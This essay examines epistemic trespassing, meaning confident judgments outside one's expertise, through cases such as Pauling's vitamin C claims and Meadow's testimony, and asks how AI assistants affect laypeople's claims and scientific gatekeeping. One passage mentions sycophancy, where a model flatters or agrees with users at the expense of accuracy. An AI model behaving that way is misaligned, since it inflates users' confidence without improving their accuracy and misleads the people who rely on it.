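# AI assistance and confident claims outside one's expertise

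## What epistemic trespassing is

The chemist Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for his work in chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named this kind of conduct in *Epistemic Trespassing*, a 2018 article in *Mind*. He describes epistemic trespassers as people who are competent to judge well in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack that competence. A trespasser can be right, but Ballantyne attributes this to luck, because the person did not respond to the evidence in a reliable or responsible way. His definition relies on the words "field" and "expertise", which he uses more precisely than usual.

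A field is a set of questions. The set can be very small, so a single university department may contain many fields. Fields can also overlap, as when biochemists and molecular biologists work on some of the same questions with different resources. In *Do your own research!*, an article on whether laypeople should investigate expert topics for themselves, Neil Levy (2022) defines expertise narrowly. He argues that an expert in cognitive neuroscience will often be unable to assess the claims of a developmental neuroscientist, and that a historian who knows the farms and markets of Renaissance Italy may be unable to judge claims about the intellectual life of its cities. If Levy is right, experts can trespass even within their own discipline.

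An expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. Degrees and job titles mark social standing, which is separate from expertise. Experts can still be wrong. Isaac Newton held many mistaken views, but he was an expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the evidence and knew how to weigh it. Experts also know which of their field's questions are still open. This probably matters a good deal for outsiders, because someone who cannot tell a settled question from an open one has little basis for deciding how sure to be.

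Some questions need evidence or skills from more than one field, and Ballantyne calls them hybridized. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Philosophers once handled the question of free will with analysis and thought experiments, and neuroscientists and psychologists now bring experiments to it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives an example from the pandemic: someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to say whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. Experts can easily trespass on questions like these without noticing, because part of the question is within their field and there is no clear sign of where their expertise ends.

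### Missing evidence, missing skills, or both

An outsider can lack a field's evidence, its skills, or both, and Ballantyne treats these as three kinds of case.

One way to trespass is to make a judgment without the relevant evidence. Reviewers of the philosopher Colin McGinn's 2011 book *The Meaning of Disgust* complained that he had bypassed what empirically minded scholars already knew about disgust. As Ballantyne reports it, they were criticizing McGinn's ignorance of past research, not an inability to follow it. McGinn replied that his main question belonged to philosophy alone. If so, he had not trespassed, and the exchange suggests that people will often dispute whether a judgment was a trespass.

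The paediatrician Roy Meadow misused statistics when he testified for the prosecution against Sally Clark, an English mother on trial for murdering her two babies. He put the chance of one unexpected infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, squared it, and told the court that the chance of two was 1 in 73 million. The Open University's free online course *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* explains that he should have multiplied the chance of the first death by the chance of a second given the first. Squaring the figure assumes that the deaths are independent, but a shared cause such as a genetic condition would make the second far more likely, and there was evidence of other such deaths in Clark's family tree. Meadow also treated 1 in 73 million as the probability that Clark was innocent, which can't be worked out without also knowing how rarely mothers murder two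 of their children. The course casts doubt on the 1 in 8,543 figure too, but a statistician would have been unlikely to make most of these mistakes.

Mark Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, describes a Texas case where both are missing. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a prisoner with HIV, spat twice in a guard's face during an attempted escape, and the state tried him for attempted murder. Texas law required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, yet Paul Cameron, a psychologist with no training in medicine or the life sciences, testified as an expert that a person could catch the virus from being spat on, and the jury convicted Weeks. Cameron's claim to expertise seems to have rested on the time he spent reading the literature. An orthopaedic surgeon who had "begun researching AIDS on her own" gave similar testimony. Satta considers her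 trespass slightly less blatant because she had medical training, which suggests that trespassing comes in degrees.

### Investigating and pronouncing

Ballantyne objects to confident opinions on questions beyond one's competence. He accepts that people may properly investigate such questions, and thinks that doing so is often better than adopting a view on them. A writer can also avoid trespassing by making a conditional claim, such as "if the neuroscientists are right about *p*, then *q* follows." The writer then vouches for the step from *p* to *q* and leaves it to the neuroscientists to establish *p*.

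Levy draws a similar but stricter line for laypeople. He recommends what he calls exploratory inquiry, which means studying the evidence to understand the expert view without expecting to be able to confirm or refute it. He thinks a layperson who tries to find out whether the experts are right is more likely to end up with a false belief than one who takes their word.

A retired engineer who spends a month reading about dark matter is investigating. The engineer trespasses by then announcing that dark matter does not exist, but not by posting a list of puzzles and asking physicists where the reasoning goes wrong. The reading could be the same in all three cases. Even the confident announcement may be excusable, since Ballantyne considers several defences that a trespasser might offer, as well as an "easement", or right of way, which a person gains by having an expert in the other field test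 the answer.

### What trespassing is not

Unlike trespassing, fraud requires dishonesty and can happen within an expert's own field. The US government's Office of Research Integrity defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and expressly excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Fraud and trespassing can also occur together. Satta allows that the witnesses against Weeks may have testified in bad faith, but holds that they trespassed whatever they believed, because they asserted claims beyond their competence.

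Paper mills are businesses that produce manuscripts, often fake ones, and sell authorship of them. The buyer wants a publication and may have no opinion on its contents. "Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Trespassers like Pauling do seem to care whether their claims are true, which is partly why they are so hard to argue with.

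The pseudoexpert is more closely related to the trespasser. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) uses the word only for people who seek expert status from non-experts but are unable or unwilling to do an expert's job. Its opening example is Stéphane Bourgoin, who was a prominent authority on serial killers in the French media for thirty years but had made up his FBI training and his interviews with 77 murderers. A trespasser doesn't have to want anyone's deference, and may have earned expert status in another field.

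Ordinary lay errors, such as misremembering something or repeating what a doctor wrongly said, are not trespassing. Trespassing means relying on one's own judgment without the expertise to do so, and Satta notes in a footnote that a person who reaches a conclusion by accepting someone else's testimony has not *judged* the matter.

These distinctions all depend on what the claimant knows, believes or intends, but an editor usually has only the manuscript. A weak paper from a trespasser can look much like one from a paper mill, so a rise in weak papers does not by itself show that trespassing has increased.

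### Laypeople with an AI assistant

Ballantyne writes about scholars. In a footnote he grants that people with no special expertise also hold views on technical questions, often knowing that the experts disagree, and he sets them aside. But *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, a short piece he wrote with the psychologist David Dunning, uses the term more broadly, applying it both to experts who stray outside their fields and to "untrained novices claiming knowledge about a field they don't possess".

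People made confident claims outside their expertise long before AI. *Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) describes amateurs who try to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no general method exists, yet hobbyists have spent decades on their solutions and on trying to persuade professional mathematicians that he was wrong. Anyone can understand the problem, but following the proof takes training, which makes misplaced confidence easy.

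Unlike Pauling, a layperson such as an amateur angle trisector has no Nobel Prize or other prestige from another field to make people listen. An AI assistant is a system built on a large language model that answers questions, drafts text, analyses data or runs research steps on request. It might partly make up for the missing prestige by making an amateur's paper look professional. It might also supply real evidence and skill, in which case the paper could be good.

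Satta's remark about testimony complicates matters here. If taking an assistant's word is like taking a person's, someone who asks an assistant whether two medicines interact and believes the answer is deferring, not trespassing, even if the deference is unwise. But a user has passed judgment if they have the assistant draft a paper against the standard account of dark matter, keep the arguments that sound best and publish the result under their own name. An awkward case falls between these, where a user accepts everything the assistant produces and presents it to the world as a finding. This user has only deferred in forming the belief, but Satta's verdict on the Weeks witnesses seems to apply, since they trespassed by what they asserted, whatever they believed. Someone who asserts a technical claim to others in their own name is responsible for the judgment behind it.

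### The argument about AI

Scientific claims from outside a field are screened at a few stages. A preprint server, such as arXiv, is a public archive for papers that have not gone through peer review. In moderation, volunteers or staff at the server lightly screen each submission before it appears, mainly to check that it is on topic and recognisably scholarly. In peer review, which is later and more thorough, a journal or conference asks specialists to assess a paper before its editors decide whether to publish it. Many editors also reject papers on a first reading, without sending them to reviewers. "Gatekeeping" refers to all of this screening, which determines what enters the scientific record and what gets experts' attention.

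The worry that AI assistants make trespassing worse, and that science will feel it, rests on four premises:

1. AI assistants make confident claims outside one's expertise cheaper to produce.
2. They make the people who put forward such claims surer than they should be.
3. They make the claims harder for readers to tell from expert work.
4. By doing these things, they strain gatekeeping.

The most straightforward premise is that AI reduces the effort needed to produce written claims, though this helps experts and honest learners too. The effect on trespassing depends on how much of the extra output comes from people who cannot judge it.

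The premise about confidence concerns calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If an assistant makes a user surer and also more accurate, there may be no problem. But sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, can raise confidence without raising accuracy. UC Irvine (2025) announced a related study by its cognitive and computer scientists, in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Its lead author, Mark Steyvers, uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between the models' actual knowledge and what people believe it to be. The study concerns people's trust in a machine's answers, and their confidence in their own theory, developed over weeks with a machine's help, could behave differently.

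Readers have long relied on costly signals, signs of quality that are harder for unqualified people to produce. Fluent technical prose used to be one. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, observe that citizens often take fluency as a sign of technical expertise because they have few other reliable indicators. A referee in the field has others, such as checking the derivation. Their observation could therefore apply to the public, or to a moderator with a few minutes to spare, but not to specialists or a reviewer with a week.

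Bad papers can strain gatekeeping in two ways. Screeners may miss them, or they may spot every one and still run short of time, because each takes an expert some effort to reject. Ballantyne already listed that effort among the harms of trespassing when he wrote of experts spending precious resources on refuting trespassers' mistakes. Volume alone would be enough to cause this shortage, even if AI had made nobody more confident and fooled no reader.

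## When judging outside one's field is wrong, and when it is allowed

Ballantyne's main argument is that experts usually can't reasonably stay confident of an answer once they notice that part of the question lies outside their field. Trespassing can also harm other people. Other philosophers have since argued that it is wrong for different reasons, such as how trespassers treat their audience, and whether a particular case is wrong sometimes depends on which account one accepts.

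### Ballantyne's argument

The argument concerns experts who know that a question is hybridized, such as a metaphysician who denies that anyone has free will but knows that scientists study the question too. Ballantyne has such a person reason roughly like this:

1. I judge that *p* is the right answer to a question that two fields share.
2. The other field has evidence or skills that bear on *p*, and I don't have enough of them to count as an expert there.
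3. So I reached my judgment without some of the relevant evidence or skills.
4. Judging this question in that way is neither reliable nor responsible.
5. So I seem to have broken a rule of good judgment, which gives me a reason to be less confident that *p*.

Philosophers call the reason in step 5 higher-order evidence, because it is about how someone formed a belief and not directly about whether the belief is true. A doctor who realises she has been awake for thirty hours learns nothing new about her patient, but she has a reason to recheck the dose she just worked out.

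Step 4 is the one to question, since people can sometimes ignore relevant evidence without fault. In Ballantyne's example, a mechanic knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine problem, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds nothing wrong, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one. An expert might say the same about her own field's methods. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic knows the quick test is good enough, whereas someone who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's resources are. This reply works if the question does need both fields, so much of the argument in practice will be over whether it does, as it was when McGinn defended his book on disgust.

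Ballantyne turns the reasoning into a general principle about experts who accept *p* but recognise that they lack another field's evidence about *p* or the skills to evaluate it. These experts have reason to lower their confidence unless they have reason to accept a "defence", which is a reason to think they broke no rule after all. He leaves open how far their confidence should fall.

He thinks trespassers without a defence should either gain the missing expertise or stop giving confident answers to the hybridized question. The philosopher Al Mele chose the first, harder option when scientists announced that free will was an illusion, and learned enough of the science to see what it implied. Moving to a narrower question can be difficult too. Metaphysicians could restrict themselves to whether free will is compatible with determinism, but experimental philosophers now study people's intuitions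 about that question, and philosophers of science study the laws of nature it involves.

### Three defences

One defence of judging outside one's field is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he ignores them because he thinks their methods are unreliable. A trespasser could also know that the other field's evidence would only support her view, although the evidence in interdisciplinary debates is usually mixed. But outsiders are quick to dismiss research they don't do. Many philosophers from other subfields have told Ballantyne that the Gettier problem, a well-known puzzle about the definition of knowledge, is a waste of time. To dismiss a field reasonably, an outsider must either take the word of people who know it or study it herself. If she studies it for long enough, she is no longer a trespasser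 and doesn't need the defence.

A trespasser could also claim that her own field's evidence settles the question. Sometimes it does, as with Wantzel's proof about trisecting angles. But Ballantyne asks why the other experts are still arguing if the evidence is so strong. The dispute over lockdowns shows how rarely one body of evidence is enough. An economist might hope to show from past recessions how many deaths an economic slowdown causes. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure, but even here the evidence conflicts. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. He also cites evidence that total mortality tends to fall during recessions, and says that the conflict remains unresolved.

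Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by claiming that their skills transfer to the other field. He reads Richard Dawkins this way, because Dawkins could not see what expertise philosophers of religion might have that scientists like him would lack. But even trespassers whose skills transfer would lack the other field's evidence, so this defence is not enough on its own. Ballantyne turns to psychologists' experiments on whether skills do transfer.

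### What the transfer experiments show

In a 1941 replication of a 1908 study, boys at a school in Cincinnati shot a BB gun at an underwater target. Light bends at the surface, so a boy who aimed at where the target appeared to be would almost certainly miss. The experimenters explained refraction to one group and told the other group only to try to hit the target. When they then changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation applied the principle to the new task and needed fewer shots to hit the target.

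Psychologists call this near transfer because the boys were doing the same kind of task in the same place a short time later. In far transfer, the subject matter, setting, purpose or time differs much more, as it would for an astrophysicist who takes up the philosophy of mind. Ballantyne reports that researchers are often pessimistic about the evidence for far transfer.

Sam Wineburg's 1991 study falls in between. He gave historians and high school seniors fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first battle of the American Revolution, and asked them to explain what had happened. The historians, including those not trained in American history, considered each witness's perspective and intentions when deciding how far to believe a document. The students judged the documents by their own experience. The specialists in American history did best, but the historians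 as a group did better than the students. A historian's skills therefore seem to carry over to another period or country, with some loss.

Other studies found no transfer. Children in Brazil could do the arithmetic needed to sell corn and peanuts in the street but failed at similar problems on paper in a classroom. In a 1980 experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine could not solve one about warfare, because they did not see that the two had the same structure.

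People can also transfer a skill to a problem where it doesn't apply. Experimenters gave middle school students a set of ordinary mathematics problems that also included this question: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the students gave a number. One fifth-grader, who had answered 36, explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems and that it was easy because he only had to add.

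Most of these experiments tested schoolchildren or used puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when a scientist moves to another science. The one that tested professionals found that they did fairly well. But Ballantyne claims only that trespassers rarely have good reason to believe their skills have transferred, which is easier to defend than the claim that skills never transfer. Small changes of context can prevent a transfer, so a good record in one field is weak evidence of how someone will perform in another, and trespassers by definition have no record in the new field. If a classical pianist who had never studied jazz claimed to play bebop like Oscar Peterson, Ballantyne would want to hear the pianist play before believing it.

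Trespassers also tend to lack background knowledge, so even if they know to look for alternative explanations of the evidence, they will struggle to think of any. Ballantyne makes an exception for people who know in advance that two problems have the same deep structure. The boys in Cincinnati, for example, could expect their lesson to help with any target under water, but not with one in a liquid that bends light differently.

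### Easements

Ballantyne suspects that nobody can answer most important questions without trespassing, and suggests that perhaps people should never trespass alone. His remedy is the easement, in which the trespasser works with a colleague from the other field who can supply its evidence, skills and likely criticisms. If the colleague tests the trespasser's answer and says it sounds right, the answer becomes more reasonable to hold, even if the trespasser has no direct knowledge of the field.

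Some of this reliance on colleagues is ordinary deference. If Satta is right that accepting testimony is not judging a matter, a trespasser who relies on a colleague for part of a question has stopped judging that part. The value of a colleague's check must also depend a good deal on how hard the colleague tries to find a mistake. An afternoon spent attacking the argument is worth far more than casual agreement, but Ballantyne says little about how thorough the check should be.

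In a footnote, Ballantyne raises two problems that he does not try to solve: how trespassers can know that a collaborator fairly represents a field whose evidence they don't understand well, and what they should do if the collaborator disagrees with other well-qualified experts. A chemist might ask five oncologists about vitamin C, hear objections from four of them, and write a paper with the fifth. The fifth may be honest and competent, and the chemist may sincerely believe that the collaboration has made the claim safe. An AI assistant's approval would raise the same problem, if an assistant can grant an easement at all. Ballantyne traces the difficulty to Plato, as part of the old problem of how non-experts can recognise experts.

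### Wronging the audience

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognise what they lack. He expects many trespassers not to recognise it, because people who know little about a subject often can't tell how little they know. Pauling apparently never thought he lacked the relevant expertise. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that a good account of trespassing should explain why it is wrong even when trespassers don't acknowledge it. He also thinks the explanation should depend on trespassers being experts, and should show why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others. He argues that trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect the vulnerability of novices.

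Ballantyne can still criticise an oblivious trespasser for holding an unreliable belief, but that criticism applies to anyone who guesses. DiPaolo's account better explains why Pauling seems worse than a neighbour with the same opinion about vitamin C. People had good reason to trust Pauling about chemistry, and few of them could tell where his expertise stopped.

*Advocacy*, a study of interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes scientists as abusing their authority when they present themselves as experts on topics outside their field. One interviewee was troubled by people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without saying which areas they know, and thought this also damaged their credibility in the areas they do know.

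The philosopher Mikkel Gerken, whose view Satta discusses, proposes that experts who testify outside their field, where people may take their words for expert testimony, should make clear that they are not speaking as experts. His reason is that it is morally problematic to make it harder for people to form true beliefs when one could easily have avoided doing so. He imagines a meteorologist who studies the composition of the atmosphere and is asked on local television about global warming and marine life, and a psychologist of colour vision who, as an expert witness, comments on how a defendant's troubled social environment affected him. By Gerken's rule, both should say that the topic is outside their expertise before they give an opinion.

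Satta thinks a disclaimer may be enough on television but not in court. After hours of testimony, jurors may forget it and remember only that the court presented the psychologist as an expert. The rules of evidence also make the disclaimer hard to believe, because a judge should not let a witness keep giving an opinion that requires expertise she has just said she lacks. Satta thinks expert witnesses should make no claims outside their expertise. He also finds Gerken's rule ambiguous about whether a disclaimer removes the wrong or only reduces it, as a hit-and-run driver reduces the wrong by phoning for help while driving off.

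The duty seems weaker among colleagues, who can challenge what is said. In *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), Gerken argues that when scientists make claims about a collaborator's field, this can seriously hamper joint work but doesn't always, and may even help it. Ballantyne's easements seem to require such claims, since a colleague can't test an idea that the trespasser is too cautious to state.

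### Neighbours, guardrails and squatters

If a pharmacist tells a surgeon that a dose for the surgeon's patient is ten times too high, few people would call this trespassing, because pharmacists and surgeons both learn about doses. Some philosophers conclude that Ballantyne is too suspicious of movement between neighbouring fields, because fields overlap and people can speak with authority in another field as far as it overlaps with their own. A few of the climate scientists in *Advocacy* similarly suggested that scientific training might let them speak about neighbouring fields well above a layperson's level.

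Ballantyne could accept much of this, since his definition makes the pharmacist an expert on doses. He and his critics disagree mainly about the starting presumption. He treats judging outside one's field as a problem until the person has a defence, while his critics would accept judgments from someone in a closely related field until something seems wrong. Wineburg's historians give the critics some support. But Levy's examples count against them, because someone who thinks of fields as broad and overlapping may not notice how much the questions within a single discipline can differ.

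Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are both more generous to trespassers than Ballantyne and more demanding of them. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but deny that this is enough to justify a trespass. A justified trespasser also needs to know how and to whom to defer, which Levy and Varley call a sense of the guardrails. Deferring, in their sense, means taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously and being suitably cautious in dissent. It doesn't require simply accepting what experts say. They regard a sense of the guardrails as know-how that comes from long experience in a field, and say trespassers almost always lack it.

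Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes some of this know-how. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and becomes less confident of a hypothesis that seems to conflict with it. She probably also dismisses whole lines of research because other people in her field have abandoned them. Computational linguists and glaciologists will have different habits of deference, and an outsider can't easily learn them from published papers. This might explain how a clever newcomer with good data can spend a year on an approach that everyone in the field knows is hopeless.

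A field's habits of deference can be wrong, and an outsider who learned them would learn the mistake. A field's members may also have published on a question for decades and have everyone's deference, yet lack the evidence or skills to answer it. Ballantyne's definitions allow for this because he separates expertise from social standing. If a field has no real experts, an outsider can defend judging its questions on the grounds that the field has nothing relevant to offer.

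In a milder case, experts on part of a hybridized question claim the whole of it. Epidemiologists would do this if they claimed that only they could say whether to close schools. Dunne (2024) has a related concern about education, and urges philosophers to push back against the charge of trespassing so that their contributions get the credence they deserve. The charge can be used to silence people with a legitimate share in a question.

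Levy accepts that outsiders are sometimes more reliable than the members of a corrupt field, but he wants clear signs of corruption, such as a bad track record across the whole field rather than among a few researchers who may be unrepresentative. Even then, the squatting objection only removes a reason to defer, and the outsider still needs evidence for his own view. Someone who shows that astrologers can't predict elections hasn't shown that he can predict them himself.

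### A physicist forecasts an epidemic

Suppose a new respiratory virus has been spreading for a month. A physicist at a well-known university fits a curve to the daily counts of confirmed cases. She posts, under her name and title, that the epidemic will peak in twelve days and be over by summer. She has never worked on infectious disease, and it doesn't occur to her that this matters.

Her best defence is that her skills transfer. Physicists and epidemiologists both use differential equations and fit curves to noisy data, so the two fields share some deep structure. But she also needs to know where the numbers came from. Suppose infections hold steady at 1,000 a day while expanded testing raises the share detected from 10% to 40%. Confirmed cases then rise from 100 a day to 400, and her curve shows an epidemic that has quadrupled. Her forecast could be worthless even if her mathematics were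 flawless, because, like the students who added the sheep to the goats, she would have applied a familiar method to numbers that could not be used to answer the question.

Each of these accounts gives a different reason to criticise her post. On Ballantyne's account, her belief is unreliable, and she should lower her confidence as soon as she recognises what she lacks. DiPaolo would presumably say she is abusing the trust her title brings, whether or not she recognises what she lacks. She has broken Gerken's rule by giving no warning. The philosophers who favour crossing into neighbouring fields could let her correct a mathematical error in an epidemiologist's model, but a forecast goes well beyond the overlap between her field and epidemiology. Levy and Varley might grant that she has the skills, and even the evidence if she gets the testing figures, but they would still doubt that she knows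 which epidemiologists' warnings to take seriously.

Changing the details of the case weakens some objections but not others. If she adds that she is not an epidemiologist, she has done what Gerken asks, and DiPaolo's objection is weaker because she relies less on her title for credibility. Ballantyne would still object if she is as sure as before, and it seems Levy and Varley would too. Satta's point about forgetful jurors probably also applies online, since anyone can repost her chart without the disclaimer. If she posts under a pseudonym instead, most of DiPaolo's objection no longer applies, but her belief is no more reasonable than before.

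She might also ask an epidemiologist to check the forecast before she posts it. Ballantyne would say she has an easement, as long as the epidemiologist represents the field. For Levy and Varley, much would depend on whom she asked and how she responded to objections. Under Gerken's rule, she should probably still tell readers that she is not an expert, and she could add who checked her work.

None of these verdicts needs to change if the epidemic peaks on the twelfth day, because Ballantyne would call the forecast lucky, and one correct forecast is not much of a track record.

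The accounts disagree less than they appear to, because they partly answer different questions. Ballantyne mainly asks what the physicist may reasonably believe, while DiPaolo and Gerken ask how she should treat her readers. She could fail in one respect and not the other, by holding a rash opinion but keeping it to herself, or by privately doubting her forecast but posting it confidently for attention.

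### Claimants with no standing to abuse

Suppose the same forecast comes from a retired shopkeeper who had an AI assistant fit the curve and write up the result. He has no scientific training and no title that would lead readers to trust him.

Ballantyne words his principle for experts, but his reasoning also applies to people who aren't experts in anything. The shopkeeper lacks the evidence and skills too, and he has less to carry over from other fields. Ballantyne and Dunning already apply the word "trespassing" to novices like him. Levy reserves the word for experts but describes a novice version, which he considers at least as unreliable. He argues that if experts are suspect outside their own fields, novices have even less hope of settling expert questions by their own judgment.

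Levy and Varley define a trespasser as anyone who lacks expertise and offers an opinion based on their own assessment of the evidence, which includes the shopkeeper. An assistant might supply some of the evidence and skill he lacks by finding the testing figures and fitting a better curve, but he would still lack the know-how that comes from long experience in the field. Levy and Varley's account is more demanding than Ballantyne's for people who use AI, because better data and analysis would not be enough.

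DiPaolo's account fits the shopkeeper badly. If trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority, someone without that authority can't commit this wrong, so anything wrong with his post must have another explanation. If he starts calling himself an epidemic modeller, he might become what Fuhrer and colleagues call a pseudoexpert. But he may also gain some authority without claiming any, if the assistant's prose and charts lead readers to take him for a scientist, and those readers would be as vulnerable as the physicist's.

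Gerken's rule is for experts, but his reason for it also applies to anyone whose writing readers might mistake for an expert's. The shopkeeper could easily prevent the mistake by saying at the start that he has no training and that an AI assistant did the analysis, but few people who hope to be taken seriously will want to do that.

The defence for experts who judge questions in an overlapping field offers him little, since he has no field that overlaps with epidemiology. He may know something useful about how his customers changed their habits, but that isn't enough to make a forecast. He can still object that epidemiologists claim authority over the question that they lack, an objection that may appeal to people whom experts ignore. To support it, he would have to assess the whole field's record. Levy thinks that even deciding whether someone has trespassed, or has an excuse for it, takes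 expertise that novices lack.

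## Eminent scientists who strayed, and outsiders who were right

Pauling, a great chemist, worked with a surgeon on his claims about medicine, and some of his complaints about the doctors' trials of those claims were correct. People who tell the story briefly usually leave out both facts and say only that he made the claims and doctors proved him wrong.

### Pauling and the common cold

Pauling came to vitamin C through his own research. He had shown that a defective molecule causes sickle-cell anaemia, and he reasoned that all humans share a similar inherited disorder, because our ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C and we therefore have too little of it in our blood. In 1968, as the sociologists Collins and Pinch recount in *Dr. Golem* (2005), he proposed a new branch of medicine that would treat disease by adjusting the amounts of substances the body normally contains.

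Linus Pauling based his claims about vitamin C and colds on four placebo-controlled trials. According to *Vitamin C and Infections*, a review sympathetic to the vitamin, his pooled analyses were among the earliest in medicine. He gave most weight to a trial in which schoolchildren at a ski camp in the Swiss Alps took a gram a day. It had the best design of the four, but the children were unusual in being under heavy physical strain. In five trials of people under such strain, including this one and others with marathon runners and soldiers, vitamin C halved the number of colds.

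Vitamin C does very little against colds for most people. *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (Hemilä and Chalker, 2013) pooled trials with 10,708 people from the general community and found that those who took vitamin C regularly were only 3% less likely to catch a cold. Adults who take at least a gram every day do have colds about 8% shorter, or roughly half a day in a week-long cold. Pauling seems to have handled the numbers well enough, but he probably lacked the background knowledge that would have made him hesitate to generalise from young skiers.

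### The cancer comparison

In 1971 Ewan Cameron, a surgeon at the Vale of Leven Hospital in Scotland, wrote to Pauling about patients with terminal cancer. Cameron believed that tumours spread by releasing an enzyme that loosens the surrounding tissue, and that vitamin C might help the body resist it. He had seven weeks of data on eleven patients. He told Pauling that they could soon cure cancer, though he usually described his aim as controlling it.

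This collaboration has the form of one of Ballantyne's easements, but Cameron already believed in the treatment, and Pauling had failed to interest his own colleagues at Stanford's medical school. His position was close to that of the chemist who, after four oncologists object, writes a paper with a fifth who agrees with him.

The two men's main evidence was a comparison of 100 treated patients with 1,000 untreated ones, described in a manuscript of *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer* (Cameron and Pauling, 1976). The treated patients usually received ten grams of ascorbate a day into a vein for about ten days, then took it by mouth. For each, a doctor named Frances Meuli searched the hospital's records for ten patients of the same sex and similar age with the same kind of cancer. She did not know how long the treated patients had lived. Cameron and Pauling counted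 survival from the day when doctors judged each patient untreatable. In the published version, the treated patients lived for an average of 209.6 days, 4.2 times as long as the others.

The trouble is the date from which survival was counted. Suppose two patients with the same cancer die on the same day. Doctors recorded one as untreatable 200 days earlier, and the other only 50 days earlier, on her last admission to hospital. The first seems to have survived four times as long, even if no treatment had any effect on either patient.

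The manuscript's table gives some reason to suspect this. A 76-year-old woman with colon cancer lived for 57 days on vitamin C, while her ten matched patients averaged 7.6 days. Seven of the ten died within five days of the date on which they counted as untreatable. Their cancers had surely become untreatable earlier, but Meuli's rules allowed her to count from the date of a final admission for terminal care.

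Brian Lewis of the US National Cancer Institute raised this objection, among others. *Linus Pauling Defends Himself Against NCI Attack* (Rorvik, 1977), a strongly partisan article, quotes Pauling's reply at length. Pauling pointed out that the hospital's own doctors had judged both groups untreatable, and that Meuli had only looked up the dates. He added that 200 of the untreated patients came from the same years as the treated ones and lived an average of 43.9 days. This addresses the worry that care had changed over a decade, but not the problem with the starting date, because a doctor who planned to try vitamin C could have given up on other treatments sooner.

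According to the *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials*, the patients may have been at risk of vitamin C deficiency. If so, another possible explanation is that some of them benefited from correcting a shortage, which would take a far smaller dose.

A second comparison had a weaker design. In *Vitamin C and Cancer*, a personal account, Cameron says that he and a research assistant chose the untreated patients themselves. He says he never ran a randomised trial because, as the only surgeon on the project in a small hospital, he would have needed a decade or more to find enough similar patients.

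### The Mayo Clinic trials

Randomised trials solve the problem of the starting date because patients enter the trial before chance decides who gets the treatment. At Pauling's urging, the National Cancer Institute asked Charles Moertel, a cancer specialist at the Mayo Clinic, to run one.

*Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (Creagan, Moertel and colleagues, 1979) describes a trial that enrolled 150 people with advanced cancer. The trial compared 60 patients who took ten grams of vitamin C a day with 63 who took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Median survival was about seven weeks, and the two groups' survival curves were almost identical.

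Pauling had a reasonable objection. While Moertel was planning the trial, Pauling warned him to choose patients who had not had chemotherapy, because he thought that vitamin C worked through the immune system and that chemotherapy damaged it. Most of Moertel's patients had already had chemotherapy or radiotherapy. The published paper also stated that half of Cameron's patients had received chemotherapy. The Linus Pauling Institute's *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C* (1979) gives the true number as four in a hundred, and Moertel accepted the correction. In the same press release, Pauling treated the negative result as support for his view that chemotherapy stops vitamin C from working.

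Moertel's team then tested that view in *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985). They randomly assigned 100 people with advanced bowel cancer, none of whom had received chemotherapy, to vitamin C or a placebo. Vitamin C again made no difference to survival or to how soon the disease got worse.

Pauling and Cameron found new objections. Moertel's patients stopped taking vitamin C when their tumours grew, after a median of two and a half months, whereas Cameron's had taken it until they died. Moertel's team had tested the urine of only six placebo patients, and at least one sample contained far more vitamin C than Cameron thought normal for a cancer patient. Pauling also believed that stopping the vitamin suddenly could make a tumour grow faster. In a letter quoted in Richards's (1991) history of the dispute, Pauling called the paper "fraudulent" and told the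 journal's editor that silence would implicate him in a "conspiracy to suppress the truth".

Stopping early could hide an effect on survival. But it can't explain why the disease, which Cameron had claimed to slow, progressed just as quickly in both groups while the patients were still taking their tablets. Secret vitamin C use in the placebo group could have hidden a small benefit, but it would have had to be very common to hide a fourfold one.

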